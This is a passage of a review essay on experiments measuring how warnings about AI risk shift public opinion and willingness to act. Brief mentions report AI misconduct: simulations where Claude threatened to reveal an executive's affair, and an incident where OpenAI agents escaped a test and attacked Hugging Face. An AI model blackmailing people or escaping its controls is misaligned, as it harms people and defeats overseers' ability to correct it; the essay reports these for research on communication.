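The risks article changed people's opinions two to three times as much as the benefits article. People may give bad news more weight, but with only one article on each side, the risks article may just have been more persuasive. The two sentences from 2020 had equally weak effects. The risks article also reduced people's faith in science generally, which could matter to scientists who warn about AI.

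The study's main weakness is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The comparison group had no article, so nobody in it could be removed for this reason. The groups are therefore not strictly comparable, and the results describe people who are willing to read an article about AI. The study also reports the same figures, to two decimal places, for whether people support AI's development and whether they think its benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a copying mistake.

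### Two German experiments on trust

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, asked whether framing affects trust in AI as a source of scientific information. In August 2025, they had 862 people in Germany read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some articles stressed progress, and others stressed uncertainty, possible harm and the question of who would be accountable. The researchers also varied whether the article made the chatbot sound warm and human, precise and machine-like, or neither.

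Among readers whose article used neither human-like nor machine-like wording, trust was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale after the progress version than after the risk version. The published coefficients imply a difference of about 0.03 with human-like wording and −0.05 with machine-like wording. The average across all three groups is only about 0.14. Nobody read a version that was neutral about progress and risk, so it is unclear whether the progress article raised trust or the risk article lowered it.

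In a second experiment, 868 people read either a hopeful or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then talked to a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. Which article they read made no significant difference to how much they trusted the chatbot (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.32). The worrying article left people more afraid, and people who were more afraid trusted the chatbot slightly less, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points.

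One explanation for the weak result is that people who have just used a chatbot can judge it for themselves and need an article less. If so, messages about AI may lose influence as more people use AI daily. But the result may also be weak because the article and the conversation were about different subjects.

Inattention among participants could also explain the small effects in both experiments. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed about three quarters of the participants, so they adopted a looser rule.

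### The "Doomsday" packet

The experiment closest to a real warning of catastrophe comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tested whether readers think differently about AI when a text makes it sound human. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet to check that reading could change people's opinions at all.

The packet contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models turned against the company using them. In one simulation, Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The 100 readers were Americans without computer science training, recruited between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part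 in research. They answered questions about AI before and after reading the packet, and 97 of them passed a comprehension test on it.

Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two explanations predict the same data. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and it lands heads five times in a row. The two-headed coin was certain to do this, while a fair coin had a 1 in 32 chance, so the Bayes factor in favour of the two-headed coin is 32. Here, the two explanations are that the packet changed the average answer and that it did not:

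Bayes factor = probability of the data if there was a change ÷ probability of the data if there was none

Readers judged AI's effect on society more negatively afterwards and trusted safety testing less. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't, was 147,324 for effect on society and 36.87 for safety testing. For loss of control it was 0.68, which slightly favours no change, but Hou and colleagues treat anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

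The odds that an explanation is true, given new evidence, are the odds one gave it beforehand multiplied by the Bayes factor. Someone who had put the odds at a thousand to one against the packet changing views of AI's effect on society should now put them at about 147 to 1 in favour. For a change in trust in testing, someone who started at even odds should now be about 97% sure.

The Bayes factor of 147,324 also doesn't measure how far opinions moved. The average shift was 0.40 points on a five-point scale, which would result if two in five readers moved one step, say from "slightly positive" to "neutral", and the rest did not move.

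The loss-of-control result is the most surprising, since the packet was largely about that danger. It probably arose because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The first set included fairly mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions. The second included the claim that people may one day be unable to turn advanced AI off. Fewer people will agree with the stronger statements, whatever they have read.

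The other 718 participants serve as a comparison group to account for this. Researchers had randomly assigned them to four packets that took no side on AI, and they answered the same two sets of questions. The table compares the average changes on the five-point scales.

| Subject | Same question before and after? | Doomsday packet | The four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher = more positive) | Yes | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
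| Effectiveness of safety testing (higher = more effective) | No | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Loss of control (higher = more worried) | No | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

Agreement about loss of control fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers. All five groups had started within 0.06 points of one another, but afterwards the Doomsday readers were more worried than each of the other groups, by between 0.19 and 0.63 points. The packet therefore probably increased fear of losing control, but the switch of questions hid the increase. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

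The same comparison makes the other two effects look larger than reported. Readers of the neutral packets became slightly more positive about AI and its testing, so the gap between them and the Doomsday readers was about half a point on each.

There was moderate evidence that the packet did not change whether readers expected AI to replace human workers, or how much they blamed users and developers when AI causes harm. Readers seem to have responded to the packet's subject rather than turning against AI in general.

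But the packet combined a famous scientist's regrets, a laboratory result and a catalogue of disasters, so the study can't show which of them persuaded people. The group was also small, and Prolific users are not typical Americans. Across the whole study, 43% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 26% were Republicans or leaned Republican.

### Does it matter if AI sounds human?

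The main experiment used the four neutral packets, two about large language models and two about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites like Netflix. The two packets on each topic had the same content in different words. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them".

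The wording made hardly any difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. Small effects could still exist, or build up over years of reading such language.

Readers apparently cared much more about what AI might do, according to the text, than about whether the text described AI as if it were a person. This is some evidence against the common complaint that such descriptions frighten or mislead the public. It also weakens the "AI anxiety" index of newspaper headlines, which counts them as a source of unease.

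### An hour with a warning

The March 2026 Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book tested a spoken warning. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. One of Kestin's objections was that language models may understand human goals better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

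About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of existential risk rose by about 6 percentage points. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably made their estimates higher both before and after.

The median rose much further, from 50% to 70%, but mostly because of how the survey grouped answers. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range. If the median person moves up one range, the median jumps by 20 points.

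People who knew less about the subject beforehand raised their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among the 31 people with moderate knowledge and 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

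This pattern makes sense if an argument changes people's opinions most the first time they hear it. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just learned something striking may have been more likely to say they had known little before. The ten "experts" are also too few to support any conclusion about experts, and they weren't necessarily AI researchers. Audience members at all levels of familiarity began with similar estimates, around ten times the 5% median in the 2023 survey of researchers.

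People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among those who had known a little beforehand. Because this change took only an hour, some of the added confidence may reflect a persuasive speaker more than a better understanding.

Before the event, 93% of this self-selected audience already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares both ran the event and wrote the study, and one of them leads an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. They acknowledge most of these limits. In addition, 40 people answered only the first survey. If the least impressed were the most likely to leave early or skip the second, the true rise was smaller.

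### How large the changes are and how long they last

The studies used different scales, but each change can be expressed as a share of its scale's full range.

| Message | What changed | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence on AI's dangers, against no message (Bingaman and colleagues) | Lower support for AI | 2% (not statistically significant) |
| Progress article against risk article (Silva Luna and colleagues) | More trust in AI | 2% on average, 7% with neutral wording |
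| Mock article on benefits, against a definition | More support for developing AI | 4% |
| Mock article on risks, against a definition | Less support for developing AI | 11% |
| Doomsday packet, before and after (Hou and colleagues) | More negative view of AI's effect on society | 10% |
| Harvard event, before and after (Kestin and Soares) | Higher estimate of extinction risk | 6% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because some measure changes in people's estimates of extinction risk and others measure changes in their support for AI. Still, even the strongest messages moved the average by about a tenth of the scale. On a seven-point scale, a shift of 11% is equivalent to two in three readers moving by one point. That could change the result of a close vote, but it is far from converting most people from one side to the other.

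A longer text did not necessarily change opinions more. The 400-word article on risks had about as much effect as several pages of the Doomsday packet. The article may have been more effective because it discussed schools, jobs and hospitals, which readers know from their own lives.

None of these researchers surveyed people again days or weeks later. In the article-based German experiment, participants finished the whole survey in nine minutes on average, and the Harvard audience answered the second survey right after the event. On other political subjects, the effect of a single message usually shrinks over the following weeks, though some of it may remain. Without follow-up surveys, the percentages in the table are best read as upper estimates of one message's effect.

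Real campaigns also repeat their messages. Many small effects could add up, but people may stop listening after hearing a warning ten times. The weaker response among well-informed people at Harvard fits the possibility that repetition makes people stop listening.

### When people hear both sides

Outside an experiment, someone who hears that AI could kill everyone will probably also hear that this is nonsense. In the 2020 experiment, the group that read both sentences gave AI an average support of 2.55, close to the 2.50 of the group that read neither. This is only weak evidence that the two sentences cancelled each other out, because the group that read both did not differ significantly from either group that read only one, and each sentence had little effect on its own.

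The Canadian series Munk Debates provided a tougher test on 22 June 2023 with a live debate on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it, using both kinds of dismissal. LeCun said that people would keep AI under control, and Mitchell said that the threat was science fiction.

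The share of the audience agreeing with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, while the share disagreeing rose from 33% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) declares the sceptical side the winner by a three-point swing. Support for the warning fell slightly here, where opponents could reply, but rose at Harvard, where a moderator raised the objections.

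The Munk vote is weak evidence, however. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system apparently failed at the end, so the organisers asked people for their votes by email. Nobody knows how many replied. Von Wendt, who favours the warning side, noticed that an informal show of hands among people seated behind the stage was almost even.

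Even with perfect voting, a three-point fall would not show that the sceptics had argued better, because a side that starts with two thirds of the audience has more people to lose. If a tenth of each camp had switched for no reason, 6.7% of the audience would have left the majority and 3.3% would have joined it. Support for the motion would then have fallen to 63.6%, almost exactly the published result.

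For the same reason, Munk Debates (2023) was wrong to conclude, in a notice a few days later, that only 3% of the audience changed their opinion. The net change was three points, but many more people may have switched in opposite directions. Before the debate, 92% had said they were willing to change their minds.

Von Wendt suspects that Mitchell's complete rejection of the danger made LeCun's position look like a reasonable middle ground, since LeCun accepted that superintelligence is possible. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by giving people a warning together with a moderate dismissal, an extreme one or both. One reader of von Wendt's essay thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best arguments but still moved towards Bengio, because the reader already knew the sceptics' case. As at Harvard, new arguments may influence people more than good but familiar ones.

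Over longer periods, how opinions change may depend on which message people encounter more often, an idea political scientists call the "loudness hypothesis". Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) examined it in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* by surveying the same Americans more than once between March and October 2020. During those months, 55% of news coverage presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box.

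People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both ideas when describing AI in their own words, so hearing one side had not displaced the other. How closely they followed such news also predicted how their support for AI changed over the period. This was not an experiment, and people who choose to read about technology differ from others in many ways, but it is the only one of these studies to cover months rather than minutes. According to CARMA's figures, the share of negative articles about AI has since risen, more than doubling between 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the loudness hypothesis is right, regular readers of technology news should now be growing warier of AI, even if no single article changes their minds much.

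## Which kinds of warning persuade people

Someone warning the public about AI can frighten people or offer them hope, cite experts or explain the danger, and talk about extinction or about jobs. Several groups have compared such warnings. Most of these groups want the warnings to succeed, and they measured success in different ways.

A warning can affect at least four things: belief, or how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is; worry, or how much the prospect bothers them; support for a policy, such as a law or a pause; and action, such as signing a petition. People are often high on one of these and low on another. A man who puts the chance of extinction at 20% may hardly ever think about it. A mother who finds the idea of extinction ridiculous may campaign for an AI regulator because of what a chatbot told her son.

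### Fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because it gets out of control. One article covered only the danger, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a comparison group. Lightspeed Grants, a programme that funds work on existential risk, supported the study.

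| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher after all three articles than in the comparison group; highest after the hopeful one, but the three did not differ significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause | Highest after the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles |

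The fearful article raised the share of people who called the risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, from 2% to 9%. It also cut the share who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of the comparison group's level. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which offset part of its effect.

The more frightened people were, the more they supported a federal agency to regulate AI. But the hopeful article made people more confident that regulation would work, and this confidence seems to have influenced their support even more than fear did. Someone who is terrified of AI but thinks no government could control it has little reason to want a new agency.

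Research on other dangers supports this. Maskell (2022) concludes from evidence in several fields that frightening messages work best when they pair a threat with an effective way to respond, and that offering this response is what leads to action. For AI, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey analysis, found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, while people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support it. These findings are correlations, and Roniger's explanation also rests partly on correlation, because she randomly assigned the articles but not people's confidence in regulation. People who already liked regulation may have been more willing to believe that it works.

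Roniger found that Republicans perceived more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. Confidence in government may also help explain this. If Republicans doubt that federal agencies do anything well, frightening them further may not persuade them to support a new one.

People who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause, which makes sense, since there is less reason to stop if efforts to make AI safe are going well. The best message therefore depends on what the campaigner wants. A group that wants a regulator could use any of the three articles, but MIRI, which wants nobody to build superintelligence, would probably do better with the fearful one.

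Roniger used only one article for each emotion, so something other than fear or hope may have caused the differences. She wrote all three articles herself to keep them comparable but acknowledged that they differed in other ways. She also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance, and she asked readers to treat her results with caution.

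### Ten arguments and a song

In September 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young published the results of four small polls for AI Impacts, which had compiled ten arguments that AI is an existential risk. They wanted to know whether the arguments they thought weakest would also fail to persuade the public. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round. Each estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read a short summary of one argument and rated how compelling it was, then estimated the probability again.

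In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. If the arguments had no effect and people changed their answers at random, a gap as large as the one between 20% and 15% would appear about 6% of the time. Some of the changes were random. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice.

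In an earlier round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. After reading them, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The first round was small and people were not randomly assigned to the rounds, but the comparison suggests that testing a warning without counterarguments exaggerates how much it can persuade people in public, where opponents can reply.

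Grace and Young also tested a "control" argument. They introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates of the risk, but third from the top for being compelling. Apparently many people rated whether the text was believable rather than whether it was a reason to fear extinction. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Campaigners who ask an audience whether a message is convincing may therefore choose one that doesn't change people's minds.

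The table groups the arguments by how much they raised people's estimates.

| Result | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Best | AI gives some people the power to impose a future that others would hate; AI helps people create dangerous technologies; events move too fast for people to control |
| Middle | AI dominates people as people dominate other species; capable AI agents pursue goals that conflict with human welfare; people hand over most decisions to AI because it makes them better |
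| Worst | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside; AI will have large effects, which tend to bring large risks; AI makes competition more intense; experts take the risk seriously |

With only about 45 people for each argument, the exact order is unreliable. An earlier experiment, *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) on the blog Slate Star Codex, compared several essays about AI risk and found little evidence that any of them was more persuasive than the others. Still, the top two arguments are both about what people would do with AI, while the argument that AI itself would pursue harmful goals, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky made famous, came in the middle. Members of the public may find it easier to believe that people would misuse a powerful AI than that the AI itself would be dangerous.

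### Do experts persuade?

The appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive, although people who warn about AI often use it. The 2023 extinction statement, for example, was little more than such an appeal.

The poor result may have been due to the probability quoted. In its version of the argument, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* states that the typical AI researcher or forecaster often gives "substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" to extinction or similar disempowerment. But the typical participant had started with an estimate of 11%, and the average was 24%. Even 5% would reassure someone who started at 24%, and giving the two figures equal weight would bring that person down to 14.5%. Such people would have lowered their estimates because they trusted the experts, so the poor result is not good evidence that experts lack influence.

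A fair test would compare the effects of citing different estimates. Geoffrey Hinton's, for example, are well above 5%, and citing him might have raised people's answers. A campaigner who cites a well-known individual with a high estimate is using a number less representative of experts than a survey median, but the median may sound low to people who are already worried.

People may also distrust experts on this subject for good reasons. Readers of the forum LessWrong, who know far more about the debate than most people, also found expert opinion the least compelling of the ten arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One explained that AI experts had mostly dismissed the idea of AGI in the past, and that slight changes in a survey's wording could shift their forecasts by 20 years.

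Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* compared four short texts in a pilot study and found that expert opinion did better. The participants were 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and 80 recruited through Prolific. Each person read one text and reported how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risk, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), and their support for federal regulation.

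| Text | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A story about gradually losing control of AI | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Experts' warnings | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| An analogy with an eight-year-old who has to hire adults to run a company | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| AI that takes its goals literally and seeks power | 1.24 | 1.60 |

The differences in concern were not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 18% of the time. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, was more impressed that 79% of people reported becoming more concerned. In the AI Impacts poll, only 20% raised their estimates. Wilson's study measured worry and the poll measured belief, but the gap is probably due more to Wilson asking people whether the text had influenced them instead of comparing their answers before and after. His question offered three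 answers for people who had become more concerned and only one for people who had become less concerned, and most participants could guess which answer he hoped for.

Experts can change opinions on other questions about AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agree increased support for AI. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes workers who were managed by an algorithm for a time. Whether the experience was good or bad had no effect on their views about governments using AI. Reading expert commentary did change those views, even among people whose existing beliefs it contradicted, and the change was still measurable days later. Neither study was about extinction, on which experts disagree much more.

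### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of topics. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The study comes from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, which want the public to demand stronger rules for AI.

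The study used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. They picked the message most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. A message scores well if people often pick it as most likely and rarely as least likely. For example, a message that appears 100 times and is picked as most likely 40 times and least likely 15 times has a net score of 25 points.

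Messages about jobs did best. The three about children came second and performed most consistently. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, and existential risk ranked last. According to the abstract, it was last "across all demographics", but in the results section it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

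The method forces people to choose, so one theme must come last even if all six are persuasive. Because no group saw a neutral message, the test can't show whether the extinction messages had no effect, a small positive effect or a negative one. It also relied on people to predict their own behaviour. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues heard that people care deeply about jobs but rarely connect the threat to their own job with politics, because they see retraining as their personal responsibility, so the winning theme may worry people more than it moves them to act.

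A larger British trial found a different warning most effective. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a July 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the group's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Trippenbach and colleagues had not tested environmental messages. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing* lists the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund among the group's recent funders. An independent replication would be useful because a funder has an interest in the environment, but this is no reason to dismiss the result, since the researchers had registered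 their plans in advance.

Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries. This is fairly good evidence that it is a poor subject for getting people to act, at least compared with the alternatives. Roniger found that frightening people about extinction does change their beliefs, and these results don't contradict that.

### Three explanations for the result

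Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction does badly. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations for AI.

1. People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would then attract attention at first, but most people would go on to dismiss it.
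2. People underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every month, it grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which almost nobody guesses correctly. A story like "AI 2027", in which AI speeds up its own development, may therefore feel unrealistic.
3. People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nearly everyone has had a job or been a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

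The first explanation is the weakest. A project involving 21 laboratories failed to reproduce the result of a classic experiment on terror management theory. The theory also doesn't fit the researchers' own examples very well. They suggest that messages about children are powerful partly because of news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, but these stories are also about death. They also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed public opinion. They think it worked because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers remembered the Second World War. If that is right, people will listen to a message about mass death as long as they can picture it.

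The evidence is mixed on whether warnings about the speed of AI progress persuade people. In the 2016 experiment, the steps that readers doubted most included a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent very quickly. But in the AI Impacts poll, the argument that events will move too fast for people to control was one of the three that most raised estimates of the risk. People can accept that AI may advance dangerously fast without being able to calculate how fast. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't require readers to understand exponential growth either, because its main claim has no dates.

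The third explanation fits later events best. By the entrepreneur's count, more than 800 American community groups were organizing against data centres by 2026, and the number had more than doubled in the first three months of that year. The groups object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, all of which people notice at home.

The warnings of September 2026 are harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon's post was explicitly about everyone dying, and it reached a huge audience. Trippenbach and colleagues had predicted that a bold message would catch people's attention but that most people would then dismiss it, so the post's reach alone doesn't contradict them. The accord and the bills that followed came from company heads and politicians, so they are little evidence of how most of the public responded after reading the post.

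The 2025 test took place nine months before the Hugging Face attack, so its messages about extinction could not mention it. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether extinction still ranks last now that people have an example of AI agents escaping their controls.

### A real incident

Warnings about AI also seem to work better when they are vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which people read stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but stories about a single identifiable victim increased it more than stories about large numbers of people. Participants found the individual stories more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. Extinction would have billions of victims, but campaigners have no actual victim to describe, so they have to make the risk concrete in some other way.

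The research firm Engagious found one persuasive kind of warning partly by accident, using dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show their reactions from moment to moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes two rounds with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Engagious doesn't name its client or give the number of participants. It calls the script in favour of AI the "opposition" script, which suggests that the client wanted stronger safety rules.

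In July, Engagious used a script that cited the fears of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies building the technology, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced this argument with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped seeing future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

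The incident was probably more persuasive than the names, but this wasn't a controlled comparison. Different people may have attended each round, and Engagious made other changes to the script that could have contributed. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly because users didn't think it applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanizing. It also admitted that the danger sounds like a Hollywood movie. News coverage between the rounds is unlikely to explain the difference, though, because most participants had not heard about the attack.

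The result is also better evidence about company heads than about experts in general. A listener may think that Altman understands AI well and still suspect that he has a commercial motive. Retired researchers or military officers might have persuaded conservatives better, but Engagious did not test them.

Participants in August compared the attack to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Like the film pictures in the 2020 experiment, the comparison apparently didn't weaken the warning. A familiar story may help people imagine the danger once they have some reason to think it is real. But the script had already mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted the comparison.

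The opposition script did badly. Participants did not believe its promises of dramatically better health, food production and economic growth, or its claim that AI would solve its own energy problem. They also rejected AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, a benefit that Andreessen emphasizes. The script may have done badly partly because people who favour regulation are unlikely to commission the best case against it.

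A broader survey suggests that optimism has more supporters than the dial tests imply. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 32% of American voters agreed and 31% disagreed with a statement by Andreessen calling AI possibly the best thing civilization has created, and its development a moral obligation. The institute, a conservative think tank critical of the industry, describes this as "a mere 32%", but voters were about evenly split and more than a third took neither side. Because the statement also calls AI "far from a risk that we should fear", it tests an optimistic dismissal more directly than Engagious' script about benefits did.

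### From opinion to action

Participants in the July dial tests supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Campaigners for such rules may therefore not need to persuade people that AI could kill everyone, since people can want safeguards against a disaster they don't expect.

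A campaigner's description of the policy also mattered. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials would enforce them competently, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Both groups questioned whether regulation would work, and Roniger found the belief that it would work to be very important.

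A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, makes little sense to someone who doesn't fear superintelligence, and Engagious did not test one. Its finding therefore helps supporters of audits and incident reports more than people who want AI development to stop.

Only the British trial recorded people's actions. By the end, more than a quarter of its participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is a high share, but signing takes only a few seconds. The figure also combines readers of all the messages, so it doesn't show that any particular warning caused people to sign.

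In that trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Roniger found that fear increased support for a pause, but the two findings could both be true, because fear may change people's opinions while anger gets them to act. However, Social Change Lab did not randomly make some people angry, so the link may exist because people who already join protests are quicker to anger. If anger does cause action, the 2023 extinction statement was badly designed for a mass movement, because it accused nobody and so gave the public no one to be angry with.

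The entrepreneur supports the trial's conclusion by comparing two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, and the project was abandoned. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because marching takes much more effort than signing a petition. The petitioners also had a better chance of winning, because they were asking local officials to reject a single building, while the marchers wanted several governments and some of the world's richest companies to change course.

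## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

According to the distraction hypothesis, extinction warnings draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing. They might therefore do harm even if they persuade few people to act. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had this worry before ChatGPT was released.

The best-known advocates of the view that extinction warnings distract from present harms work in AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They accused the letter's supporters of ignoring exploited workers, stolen data and the growing power of a few companies in favour of imaginary "powerful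 digital minds". This accusation was slightly unfair, since the letter also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, argued that companies use talk of extinction to misdirect regulators. They wanted regulators to address wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography instead.

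The strongest version of the hypothesis rests on the limits of attention. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by four researchers, argues that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. If a famous scientist tells a committee that everyone may die, an arrest based on a faulty face match may seem minor. People harmed by AI today often have little money or influence, so they have the most to lose when attention is scarce. This argument applies even if the risk of extinction is real and nobody is using it as marketing.

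The hypothesis combines three claims: warnings make people care less about present harms, take up space in the news, and take up lawmakers' time and money. Any of these could be true without the others.

### The Zurich experiments

Researchers have directly tested only the claim about individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced by ideology and gender.

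Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up likelihood and seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions.

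The table shows how answers differed between people who read about catastrophe and people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, we would expect three or four to pass the usual significance test by chance, so the last column uses their stricter, adjusted test.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after adjustment? |
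|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
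| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

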